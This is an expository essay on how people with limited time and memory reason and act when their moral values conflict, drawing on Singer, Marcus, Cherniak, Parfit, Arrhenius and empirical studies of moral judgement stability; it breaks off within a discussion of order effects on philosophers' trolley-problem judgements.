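# Reasoning and Acting on Inconsistent Moral Values with Limited Cognition

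## What makes a value system inconsistent

A value system is everything that an agent (anyone who makes choices, here usually a person) relies on to judge what is right or good. It includes judgements about particular cases, preferences between outcomes, and general principles, such as the rule that people should keep their promises. A value system is inconsistent when some of its parts cannot all be right together. The person who holds it may never have noticed the inconsistency, because the conflicting parts seldom come to mind together.

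Moral philosophers have long asked whether a sound ethical theory could give one person two duties that she cannot both carry out. Logicians have studied what follows from a contradiction, and decision theorists, who study rational choice, have studied what goes wrong for someone whose preferences are circular. Real people run out of time, forget things and make mistakes, so they have to reason and choose while some of their values still conflict. Much of the older work assumes instead that an agent can find and remove every conflict.

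### The drowning child

A well-known case comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who was writing during the refugee emergency in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, and he takes it as plain that he ought to do it anyway. Later retellings often replace the mud with a ruined pair of shoes, which makes it easy to state the cost as a sum of money. Suppose that the same sum, sent to a relief fund, would save a child in another country. Each of these statements then has some appeal:

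- (a) Letting a nearby child drown to save your shoes is wrong.
- (b) Declining to give the same sum to save a distant child is permissible.
- (c) Distance alone makes no moral difference.
- (d) The two cases differ only in distance.

These statements form an inconsistent set, meaning that they cannot all be true. If the two cases differ only in distance, and distance alone makes no moral difference, then the two refusals have the same moral status. Letting the nearby child drown is wrong, by (a), so declining to help the distant child must also be wrong. But by (b), declining is permissible, and therefore not wrong.

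Dropping any one of the four removes the contradiction. Someone could drop (a) and hold that neither child has a claim on her shoes. Few people would want this view, but it is consistent, and consistency is not enough to make a value system good.

Singer drops (b). He argues from the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He also states a stronger version, which requires any sacrifice short of something of comparable moral importance, but he needs only the weaker one. Buying new clothes to look well dressed meets no important need, so on his view it is wrong when the money could go to famine relief. He knew that most people judged otherwise, but replied that how people judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is valid.

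A defender of ordinary practice might instead reject (c) and hold that nearness itself creates duties. Singer answers that any principle of impartiality rules out discriminating against people merely because they are far away. He concedes that we may be better placed to judge what a neighbour needs, but that is a point about knowledge, so it bears on (d). He also thought that relief organisations with expert observers on the spot had mostly removed this advantage.

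It is easier to dispute (d), because the two cases differ in many ways besides distance. You may be the only person at the pond, while millions of others could help the distant child. Singer considers the argument that if everyone in circumstances like mine gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees, so I need give no more than £5. He replies that the premise is hypothetical, since others were not giving £5. By his figures, the refugees had received about £65 million of the £464 million needed to keep them alive for a year. The online *Study Guide* to Singer's paper lists further objections under the headings of salience, repeatability and emergencies. Roughly, the child in the pond is in plain view, a person meets such a child perhaps once in a lifetime, and a drowning is a sudden accident, while poverty is a lasting condition. Anyone who thinks one of these differences matters morally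 can reject (d) and keep (a), (b) and (c).

Logic shows that at least one of the four statements is false, and it cannot show which.

### Contradictions, conflicts and cycles

In the simplest kind of inconsistency, two statements contradict each other. For example, a person might believe that lying is always wrong, but also that her grandfather was right to lie to the police to protect a refugee. These beliefs can't both be true under any circumstances. The four statements in the drowning-child set can't all be true either, but this is harder to notice because no two of them contradict each other.

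In a conflict in practice, by contrast, an agent cannot obey all of her principles in her current situation, though she could in other circumstances. Suppose you have promised to drive a neighbour to the airport on Saturday, and have also promised to drive your sister to hospital whenever her labour begins. If it begins on Saturday morning, you ought to keep each promise but cannot keep both.

In 1980, the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a definition of consistency that separates this predicament from a contradiction. On her account, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world (a complete way that things might have been) in which the rules are "all obeyable in all circumstances in that world". The rules are inconsistent only if there is no such world. McConnell (1988) quotes this definition in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* and notes that it mirrors the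 classical definition of consistency for statements. His own example of the predicament is a promise to meet a student that clashes with the duty to help an accident victim.

The two promises pass Marcus's test because there is a possible world in which the baby arrives on Sunday and no other promises ever clash. The rule "keep your promises" is therefore consistent, and your conflict on Saturday comes from the timing of the birth. By contrast, a code with the rules "give something to the poor every year" and "never give anything away" is inconsistent, because nobody could obey both rules in any possible world.

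Marcus's test is lenient. The rules "tell the court whatever your client confesses" and "never reveal what your client confesses" also pass, because nobody breaks either rule in a world where no client ever confesses. McConnell gives a more realistic example. A defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also be candid with the court, and these duties conflict when the client commits perjury. There are possible worlds in which clients never commit perjury, but that doesn't help the lawyer. McConnell suspects that Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, who all tried to keep such dilemmas out of their theories, wanted a theory that is not only consistent but also never recommends incompatible actions.

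A conflict in practice can also turn into a real contradiction once an agent accepts certain further principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out two ways in which this happens, using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Write O(A) for "you ought to do A", where A is driving the neighbour and B is driving your sister. O(A) and O(B) do not contradict each other, even when you cannot do both, because the contradictory of O(A) is "it is not the case that O(A)". But consider this argument:

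1. O(A) and O(B).
2. If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. So O(A and B).
3. If you ought to do something, you can do it. So you can do both A and B.
4. You cannot do both A and B.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Philosophers call the principle in line 2 agglomeration and the one in line 3 "ought implies can".

The other argument uses neither of them. You ought to drive your sister, and doing so makes it impossible to drive the neighbour. Suppose that whenever you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever it unavoidably brings with it. Then you ought not to drive the neighbour (O(not-A)). But you also ought to drive the neighbour, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden, which most systems of deontic logic rule out.

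Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by rejecting one of the principles. Bernard Williams gave up agglomeration, and E. J. Lemmon gave up the claim that "ought" implies "can". Others keep the principles and conclude that there are no genuine dilemmas, so that in every apparent one, either a single duty prevails or the real duty is to do one thing or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles in the second argument are more plausibly true by definition, although most of the debate has been about the first. If the person with two promises to keep accepts all of these principles and also insists that both duties hold in full, her value system contains a contradiction on Saturday morning that it did not contain on Friday.

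Not every painful choice is a conflict of this sort. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) sets aside cases where someone can help only some of a group of equally needy people, none of whom has a particular claim on that help. Failing to confer a benefit is not always a wrong. In a real conflict, the person may feel regret after choosing, and Marcus thought that guilt could still be appropriate, according to PhilArchive's abstract of her paper.

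Two people's obligations can conflict without either person having inconsistent values. McConnell describes two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised a daughter the same doll for her birthday when the only shop in town has one left. Neither knows about the other. Act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences, may imply that Sally and Frank each ought to buy the doll, although only one of them can. The two arguments from deontic logic do not carry over directly to this case, because no single person can choose what both parents do.

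Preferences can also be inconsistent by forming a cycle. Suppose a donor prefers funding a clinic to funding a school, because the clinic saves lives. She prefers the school to an orchestra, because it helps more children, and the orchestra to the clinic, because the orchestra is in her home town. Whichever gift she chooses, there is another she would rather make, and a trader could exploit her with what decision theorists call a money pump. She can have all three preferences without contradiction. A contradiction appears only if she takes each preference as a judgement about which gift is better and also accepts that "better than" is transitive. The clinic would then be both better and worse than the orchestra.

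### Doubt, gaps and weakness of will

People with consistent values often describe themselves as conflicted, perhaps because they are unsure which moral view is correct. This doubt is called moral uncertainty, and a person can have it without accepting a contradiction. The drowning-child set gives a way to measure the difference. At least one of its four statements is false, so a person's doubts about them, expressed as probabilities, must add up to at least 100% to be coherent. If she gives each statement a probability of 75%, her doubts add up to exactly 100%. If she is 90% sure of each, they add up to only 40%, so her beliefs are incoherent even though she is slightly unsure of every statement.

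A value system may also have gaps. A donor has an incomplete ranking if she has no view about whether to fund the clinic or the school and does not regard them as equally good either. *Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2022) distinguishes such gaps precisely from inconsistency. It represents an agent as a set of attitudes, which may include beliefs, desires, preferences and intentions, and a theory of rationality as a list of the sets it allows. An agent's set is consistent if some allowed set contains it, and complete if it contains some allowed set. To become rational, an inconsistent agent therefore has to give up some attitudes, and an incomplete agent has to add some. The donor with cyclic preferences cannot remove the cycle by acquiring more preferences, but the donor with no view about the clinic and the school could fill the gap by forming one.

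Ethical theories may have either fault. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) counts a moral theory as coherent only if it covers its territory without gaps or inconsistencies. It also discusses Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who found no overarching principle to decide between a person's own good and the good of everyone. Sidgwick called the result a contradiction in practical reason, although he thought egoism and utilitarianism were each coherent on their own. On the definitions above, whether this is an inconsistency or a gap depends on which claims he accepted. If each principle states what an agent ought to do all things considered, the two contradict each other whenever they recommend different acts. If each gives her only one kind of reason, the theory lacks a ranking of the two.

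Weakness of will is a failure to act on one's moral judgements. Suppose a reader accepts Singer's conclusion and believes that she ought to give, but buys the shoes anyway. Her moral judgements are still consistent with each other. She does break one of the sample conditions given by Dietrich and his co-authors, that anyone who believes an act is obligatory should intend to do it. But if she merely lacks the intention, she is not inconsistent by their definitions, because she could meet the condition by forming it. A hypocrite, by contrast, publicly professes values that he does not live by and may not hold.

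All these people look alike from the outside, since none of them gives. Singer writes that people who buy themselves a car or new clothes feel no shame at having kept the money from the famine fund, and that giving it away does not even cross their minds. He was observing his own society and had no survey to support the claim. If he is right, most of those who did not give accepted (b) and were neither weak-willed nor hypocritical. Any of them who also accepted the other three statements had inconsistent values.

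### Agents with limited minds

An agent with unlimited powers could find and remove each of these faults. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, did much to draw attention to agents who cannot. He called the subject bounded rationality, meaning rational choice by someone whose mind and circumstances fall short of what the problem demands. Simon set out the idea in papers of 1955 and 1956, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates it with a search for a flat. To find the best flat, you would have to list every one on the market, score each for cost, size, quiet and distance from work, estimate your chance of getting it, and compare the totals. But much of this information is unavailable, and you could do little more than guess at some of the probabilities, such as the chance that one flat will still be free if the landlord of another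 turns you down.

Simon proposed that people should "satisfice" instead of comparing every option. They decide what would be good enough, consider options as they come, and take the first that qualifies. On a common reading, he meant this as the standard for judging whether a choice is rational, not as second best, so a person who stops at a good enough flat has made no mistake. Critics reply that setting the threshold well may take as much calculation as finding the best option. A buyer who takes the first car on the lot, for example, has presumably set it too low. This objection weakens the claim that satisficing saves effort, but people still lack the means to compare every option.

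Four limits matter for moral values, and a limited agent is one who falls short in any of them.

- **Time.** A child in a pond leaves a few seconds for thought.
- **Memory.** The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests that it may hold only four. On the lower figure the drowning-child set would fill it.
- **Information.** A donor can rarely observe what her money does.
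- **Computing power.** Even with every principle written down in front of her, a person can work through only so many of their combinations and consequences.

Someone who accepts all four statements about the drowning child, and who has these limits, faces three practical questions. The first is how to reason until she resolves the inconsistency, since her beliefs support both the conclusion that she must give and the conclusion that she need not. The second is how to act, because the relief fund's appeal has a closing date and doing nothing is itself a choice. The third is which of the four statements to give up, and whether to fix this inconsistency before other faults in her values. Philosophers who reason from cases may not be much help with the third question, since *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) finds that most of them are not very explicit about how they resolve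 the inconsistencies they uncover.

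## Why a limited agent cannot make all its values consistent

Someone who accepts all four statements about the drowning child can find the contradiction in a minute or two once she sees them side by side. But a whole value system contains far more statements, and the work of checking them for contradictions grows much faster than their number.

### Cherniak's calculation

A truth table is one sure way to test whether a set of statements is consistent, if the statements combine simple propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each row assigns true or false to each proposition, and the set is consistent if at least one row makes every statement true.

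The drowning-child set needs four propositions:

- N: refusing to save the nearby child is wrong.
- F: refusing to save the distant child is wrong.
- D: distance alone makes a moral difference.
- O: the two cases differ only in distance.

Someone who holds the set accepts N and O and denies F and D. She also accepts that if O is true and D is false, then N and F are either both true or both false. A truth table for the four propositions has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rows. Only one row has N and O true and F and D false, and the conditional is false in that row because N is true and F is false. So no row is consistent with everything she accepts and denies.

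Every further proposition doubles the number of rows. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. He calculated that it could not finish the table for 138 independent propositions in 20 billion years, the figure he used for the age of the universe. A proton is about 10^-13 centimetres wide, so the computer would check about 2.9 × 10^23 rows a second, or fewer than 2 × 10^41 rows in that time. The table has 2^138 rows, which is more than 3 × 10^41, so the computer would be little more than halfway through. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more propositions.

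The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the argument for 140 beliefs, whose truth table has about 1.4 × 10^42 rows, but wrongly describes this as the number of pairs of beliefs to check. There are only 140 × 139 ÷ 2 = 9,730 pairs, and a person who spent a minute on each would finish in about four working weeks. But checking pairs would miss the contradiction among the drowning-child statements, since no two of them contradict each other. There are about 15.3 million groups of four, which would take 29 years to check at a minute each without sleep, and some contradictions involve more than four beliefs.

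Cherniak also estimated that a human mind holds roughly three million items, including two million memories of particular events and 100,000 items in what he called the goal structure, the part nearest to a value system. He thought the total might be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude, and many of the items must depend logically on others. But even a value system a hundredth the size of his estimated goal structure would have 1,000 members, and if 138 of them were independent propositions, his machine could not finish checking them for consistency.

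### Objections to the calculation

Truth tables are a poor method for checking consistency. Someone who held the drowning-child set would not write out 16 rows, because she already states which of the four propositions she accepts, and one further step shows that the link fails. Computer programs called SAT solvers (for "satisfiability", the question of whether any row makes every statement true) work similarly. They try a value for one proposition, work out what follows from it, and go back when they reach a contradiction, often ruling out vast numbers of rows at once. Engineers use them on problems with many thousands of propositions. Cherniak's figures therefore show that truth tables are hopeless, but leave open whether another method might succeed.

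Moral principles are not arbitrary formulas either. If each of a person's principles had the form "if these conditions all hold, then this follows", with a single conclusion and no "not" among the conditions, a computer could check the whole set for consistency in time roughly proportional to its length. But most moral principles have exceptions. "Keep your promise unless a life is at stake" applies only if a life is not at stake, so it has a "not" among its conditions, and a set of such principles may not be as easy to check.

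No one has found a method that is fast for every unrestricted formula. Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can check a single row of a truth table. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for all of them. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, although nobody has proved it. This belief concerns the worst case, so solvers can still succeed on the problems that engineers give them. A person cannot know in advance whether her own values make an easy problem or a hard one.

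Checking consistency is harder when the statements are about "everyone" or "someone", as moral principles usually are. Logicians express such statements in first-order logic, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved undecidable in 1936, meaning that no procedure can tell, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. If a set of principles contains a contradiction, a computer that lists every possible proof will eventually find it. If the set contains none, the search may never end, and failing to find a contradiction, however long the search runs, does not prove the set consistent. Cherniak pointed out that conventional theories of rationality require an agent to perform this impossible task, and was surprised to find no earlier discussion of the point. Some particular sets can still be proved consistent, but no single method works for all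 of them.

Holding very few principles makes their consistency easier to check. A person whose only principle was "do whatever produces the most welfare" would have little checking to do among her principles. But she would still have to work out what that principle implies about each case she has a judgement on, and give up every judgement that conflicts with it.

### The cost of applying a principle

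Computer scientists have studied this kind of work for problems drawn from all three of the main families of ethical theory. Their results apply to problems with definite inputs and a definite test for the right answer. The results are mostly about the worst case, and most are about finding the best answer, though a person might settle for a good one. The NP-hardness results rule out a fast solution only if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed.

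Consequentialist theories judge acts by their outcomes. Suppose a donor could look up the value of any outcome. She would need 30 look-ups to choose the best of 30 relief projects. But if she can fund any combination of projects, and they affect each other, as when a clinic does more good in a village with a clean well, she has to look up every combination. There are 2^30 - 1 of these, more than a billion, which would take her 34 years at one per second. If the order of the projects also matters, even four projects allow 64 different plans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar calculation by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a person who makes 300 decisions in an ordinary week, with two options each, has 2^300 possible plans, or about 10^90.

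In reality, nobody can look up outcomes, so an agent has to predict them. A common way to do this is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability attached to each influence. Prediction is easy if the events form a simple chain. For networks in general, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that finding the exact probability of an event is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating it is NP-hard too. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 2003 that finding the best policy is undecidable if the agent sees only part of her situation and cares about consequences however far in the future they occur.

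Deontological theories judge acts by duties and rules, and they look easier to apply. An agent who has stored the rule "in situation X, do Y" can follow it in one step. But she has to recognise situation X, and someone must already have found the right rule for every situation she might meet. General rules that carry their own justification take more work to apply. The golden rule, for example, is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. An agent who tests 10 possible acts against 20 of her own preferences makes 200 checks. Using her own preferences has absurd results, since a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the agent tests the acts against 20 preferences of each of 50 other people, she makes 10,000 checks. A computer could still do this quickly, but the agent has to know what those 50 people want.

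Some moral theories require rules that no one would gain by breaking alone and that produce the greatest total benefit. In game theory, the first condition defines a Nash equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that finding an equilibrium with the highest total benefit is NP-hard. Consequentialists who must account for other people's choices face the same problem, so its difficulty is no reason to prefer either family of theories.

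Virtue ethics is mainly about character, and most of it resists this kind of analysis. One part that can be studied mathematically is learning from examples, which Aristotle thought necessary for practical wisdom. Suppose that a learner wants to recognise courage, and that one of H candidate rules for recognising it is correct. If she picks a rule that fits all the examples she has seen, then to be wrong about at most a fraction e of new cases, with probability at least 1 - d, it is enough for her to see

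n = (1/e) × ln(H/d)

examples, provided that they come from the same source as the new cases. With 1,000 candidates, and both e and d set at 5%, she needs about 200 examples. With a million candidates she needs only about 340. Finding a rule that fits the examples may be much harder than collecting them, and for some simple kinds of rule Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard. The learner also has to trust whoever told her which examples were courageous, and to assume that the correct rule is among her candidates. Without some assumption of this kind, past cases tell her nothing about new ones.

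Whether applying duties or evaluating outcomes takes less computation depends on how one states the problem. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), cite two earlier analyses that disagree. One found that both kinds of theory may need a number of steps that grows exponentially. The other found that checking a plan against certain duties takes time proportional to the size of the problem, while utilitarian checking belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be even harder than NP. They also ran a small simulation with ten situations, in which each possible act had a random value between -40 and +40. One program tried every act in a situation and compared all the results again whenever the situation came back. Another also tried every act but stored the best one as a rule. Both ended up choosing the best acts, but the second used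 a twentieth of the steps. This reduction depends on the same ten situations coming back with the same values.

A person with four options can usually think about all of them, and none of these results shows otherwise. But to be certain that her judgements agree with her principles in every situation she could meet, she would need answers to many problems of these kinds, including the hard ones.

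### Conflicts that computing power would not settle

An agent with unlimited computing power would still have to decide which of her conflicting values to give up. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a famous example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which philosophers call the mere addition paradox. Let a number stand for how well a person's life goes, with lives above zero worth living, and compare three populations:

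| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | the same 10 people at 10, and 10 more at 4 | 140 | 7 |
| B | the same 20 people, all at 8 | 160 | 8 |

A+ does not seem worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, a higher average, and no inequality. Yet many people judge that A is better than B, since everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B. These three judgements are inconsistent if "better than" is transitive. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement.

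The reasoning against the judgement that A is better than B can be taken much further than in this example, where giving up that judgement is tempting because a life at 8 is still very good. Suppose the original ten people also gain a little when the others arrive, rising from 10 to 10.1. The new population now seems better than A, rather than just no worse, and B still seems better than the new population, so B is better than A. Each round of this reasoning doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth. It implies that 10,240 people at about 1.07 are better than the ten people at 10 after ten rounds, and that more than ten million people at about 0.12, whose lives are barely worth living, are better after 20. Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

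Each way of avoiding the inconsistency has a drawback. Someone who ranks populations by total welfare must accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who ranks them by average welfare can say that A+ is worse than A, but she must also say that it would be bad to add ten people with wonderful lives at 9. On another view, adding a life improves a population only if that life is above some critical level, say 5, and makes things worse by the amount that it falls short. Adding eleven people at 4 then counts as -11, while adding one person in misery at -5 counts as -10, so on this view it is better to add the miserable life than the eleven good ones. A few philosophers deny that "better than" is transitive. They can keep all three judgements, but they can no longer use their ranking of the three populations to identify the best one.

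One might hope that a cleverer theory could respect weaker versions of all these judgements. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems that test this hope. One of them, which he published in 2011, uses five conditions, none of which refers to mere addition. Roughly stated, they are:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then the equal population is better.
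- There is some number of people such that a slight gain for one person never outweighs reducing that many people from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
- A slight loss for one of the best-off people is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
- There is some number of people in misery such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many of these there are.
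- For any existing population, adding a certain group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five. The proof assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that one can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Some philosophers reject the second assumption because they think that no number of mediocre lives adds up to an excellent one. Anyone who accepts both assumptions must give up at least one of the five conditions. As with the drowning-child set, being slightly unsure of each condition is not enough, because their doubts about the five would have to average at least 20%.

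Theorems like these show that some sets of plausible principles cannot all be satisfied by any consistent theory. A consistent value system is still possible, because dropping one of the principles restores consistency. But choosing which one to drop is a moral judgement that she would have to make even with a faster computer.

### Whether full consistency is a duty

If nobody can make all her values consistent, then perhaps nobody has to. The argument for this conclusion uses the principle that "ought" implies "can":

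1. If a person ought to have fully consistent values, then she can have them.
2. She can have them only if she can check all her values for contradictions.
3. No person can check all her values for contradictions.
4. So no person can have fully consistent values.
5. So it is false that a person ought to have fully consistent values.

Cherniak's calculation supports premise 3, which holds despite the objections to truth tables. A person cannot do what a SAT solver does, and she could not use one to check all of her values because she could not write them all out.

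Premise 2 is weaker, because a person might have consistent values by luck, without checking them. A defender of the argument can reply that "can" means more here than being able to succeed by luck. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe is physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers, but we would not ordinarily say that she can open it. On this reading, the argument shows that a person has no duty to make her values fully consistent, though inconsistent values might still be a fault in her.

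The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends premise 1 with an example. A ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground, and Beth is nearby. Since she cannot lift the truck, it seems wrong to say that she ought to, though she may well have a duty to phone for help. In 1982, the philosopher Paul Thagard applied the same idea to reasoning, writing that principles of reasoning should not demand more than human psychology allows. E. J. Lemmon would reject premise 1, because he gave up "ought implies can" to make room for moral dilemmas.

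Richard Feldman and Earl Conee also deny that the principle holds for beliefs. In 1985 they argued that the justified attitude is the one that best fits a person's evidence, even if she is incapable of forming it. The encyclopedia illustrates their point with a mother who has strong evidence that her son committed a crime, but cannot bring herself to assess it. It still seems that she ought to believe he is guilty. Feldman and Conee add that a teacher may set a standard for an A that most students cannot reach, and that no normal person can meet some standards of artistic excellence. These last examples are less convincing, because some students and some artists do reach the standard, while nobody could check a whole value system. A point about belief also may not carry over to duties. We may say that the mother ought to believe her son is guilty without blaming her if she doesn't, and "ought"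 then seems to mean only that the evidence supports the belief.

Another reply accepts that nobody can reach full consistency but denies that this matters much, because full consistency might still serve as an ideal by which to rank people. A thoughtful adult checks more of her beliefs than a small child does, and we naturally call her more rational for it. Physicists, similarly, learn a good deal from models without friction, although real surfaces have it. But physicists then add friction and regard the corrected model as more accurate, whereas philosophers who describe ideal reasoners often treat the ideal itself as the final standard. The ranking also works only if coming closer to consistency is an improvement, and whether it always is remains a separate question.

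The ideal and the argument from "ought implies can" are compatible. A runner has no duty to finish a marathon instantly, but we can still rank runners by their times. However, neither the ideal nor the argument provides a standard that a limited agent could deserve criticism for failing to meet.

### Minimal rationality

Cherniak tried to supply such a standard in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He wanted a position between two extremes, because no human would be rational if rationality required perfect consistency, and if it required nothing, we could predict nothing about a person's behaviour from knowing she was rational. He proposed "moderation in all things, including rationality". A minimally rational agent performs some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that appear appropriate given her beliefs and desires. She sometimes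 removes some of the inconsistencies that arise among her beliefs, and she draws some of the conclusions that follow from what she believes but need not draw them all.

Cherniak argued that a person often has better things to do than keep her beliefs perfectly consistent, so it would be irrational for her to try. He therefore did not regard accepting some inconsistency as a concession to human weakness. His argument seems at least as strong for moral values, since someone who spent her life checking them would have little time to help anyone.

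Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson both questioned whether a person with inconsistent beliefs has a definite view of the world. Suppose Albert believes one claim but denies another that it implies. No possible world matches everything he believes, so it is hard to say how he thinks the world is. Cherniak replied that we understand people like Albert perfectly well if they are rational enough in other respects. This seems right in the case of the drowning child. We can easily understand someone who would jump into the pond but throws away the relief fund's letter, and we can predict both actions.

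Kwame Anthony Appiah objected in 1990 that the standard might be too weak to tell us what an agent is. The encyclopedia illustrates this with someone who meets the standard by removing a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays. Cherniak's theory of feasible inferences partly answers the objection. In this theory, the demands on a person depend on which information she can bring to mind and how hard each inference is for her, which in turn depend on facts about human memory, such as its division into compartments. The person in the example would therefore fail to meet these demands if he ignored an obvious contradiction in front of him on another day.

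Under this stricter standard, a person who has never thought about the pond and the relief fund together has not reasoned badly, even if her values conflict. Once she has read all four statements on one page, the inference takes one step, and the fact that nobody can check 2^138 rows no longer excuses her. The standard does not specify exactly how many repairs are enough, and it does not require her to repair this conflict today if her time would do more good elsewhere.

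## How inconsistent people's moral judgements are

Under Cherniak's standard, people need only deal with conflicts they can readily notice. Psychologists' findings on how many conflicts people have seem mixed. Professional philosophers judge a famous dilemma differently depending on which dilemma they read before it, and people out for a walk have argued for the opposite of an opinion they wrote down minutes earlier. Yet most people who make a long series of trade-offs between soldiers' and civilians' lives hardly ever contradict themselves.

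Part of the reason is that the experiments measure different things. Suppose someone says in the morning that a certain lie was wrong, and in the evening that it was permissible. Her judgement is unstable, and one of her two answers must be mistaken, but she may have changed her mind in between and never held both views at once. Someone who accepts all four statements about the drowning child holds contradictory judgements at the same time, and she may hold them for years without changing her mind. So evidence that people's judgements are unstable is not enough to show that they hold contradictory ones.

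### The same dilemma a week later

The simplest test of stability is to ask people the same question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) did this in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* with six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people by causing another person's death. They analysed the answers of 288 people, nearly all British, who rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it") and rated it again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names for the second round to make people less likely to remember the stories.

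About half of the ratings changed. Many of these changes were small, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, meaning that the person switched from supporting the act to opposing it, or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto the midpoint or away from it. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, and the smallest possible one covers two, so the reversals did not come only from people who were nearly neutral. Reversals were most common in a dilemma called Gas (20%) and least common in one called Transplant (8%). The rates for the six dilemmas add up to 0.82, so the average participant reversed nearly one judgement in a week.

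Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a similar, earlier test by Helzer and colleagues, whose participants said yes or no to five such acts and answered again at least eight days later. The correlation between a person's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in how people ranked against each other and 0 would mean none. Helzer and colleagues called the judgements highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found an overall correlation of 0.66, but they emphasised the reversals. Both descriptions are fair, because many people can change sides on a particular case even with a correlation of this size. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over several dilemmas, which smooths out changes in opposite directions, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation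 for each dilemma and then averaged the results.

People's agreement with general moral statements is not clearly more stable than their judgements about dilemmas, so the instability may not be due to philosophers having designed the dilemmas to be difficult. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, one research team found retest correlations between 0.68 and 0.82, and another found them between 0.46 and 0.75. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas directly with two questionnaires of this kind and found them similarly stable.

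Rehren found that the changes could not easily be explained by people thinking about the dilemmas during the week and changing their minds for good reasons. In *How stable are moral judgments*, a blog post about the later study, Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) reports that the researchers looked into three explanations and found no evidence for any of them. Some of the reversals may be slips, such as reading the scale backwards. If the rest are real, they raise a problem for anyone who uses such judgements to test ethical theories. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare a person who reverses her judgement without a reason to two equally competent people who disagree, since in both cases we cannot tell which judgement to trust.

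### Order and wording

Many things can change in a week. In experiments on order and wording, researchers make one change, chosen because it should make no moral difference.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral scenarios to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, varying which scenario came first. Order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The scenarios were versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a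 sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, he can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, and in Drop, by opening a trapdoor that drops someone into its path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two on a seven-point scale of moral badness.

On average, people gave Switch 3.2 when they read it first, which is on the good side of neutral, and 4.2 when they read it second, which is on the bad side. Push and Drop moved much less. The order therefore also affected how many people saw no moral difference between the two cases:

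| Cases and respondents | Rated equal, Switch first | Rated equal, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all respondents | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all respondents | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Expertise did not seem to help. The specialists seemed to do worst, but this comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference between them and the other philosophers was not statistically significant.

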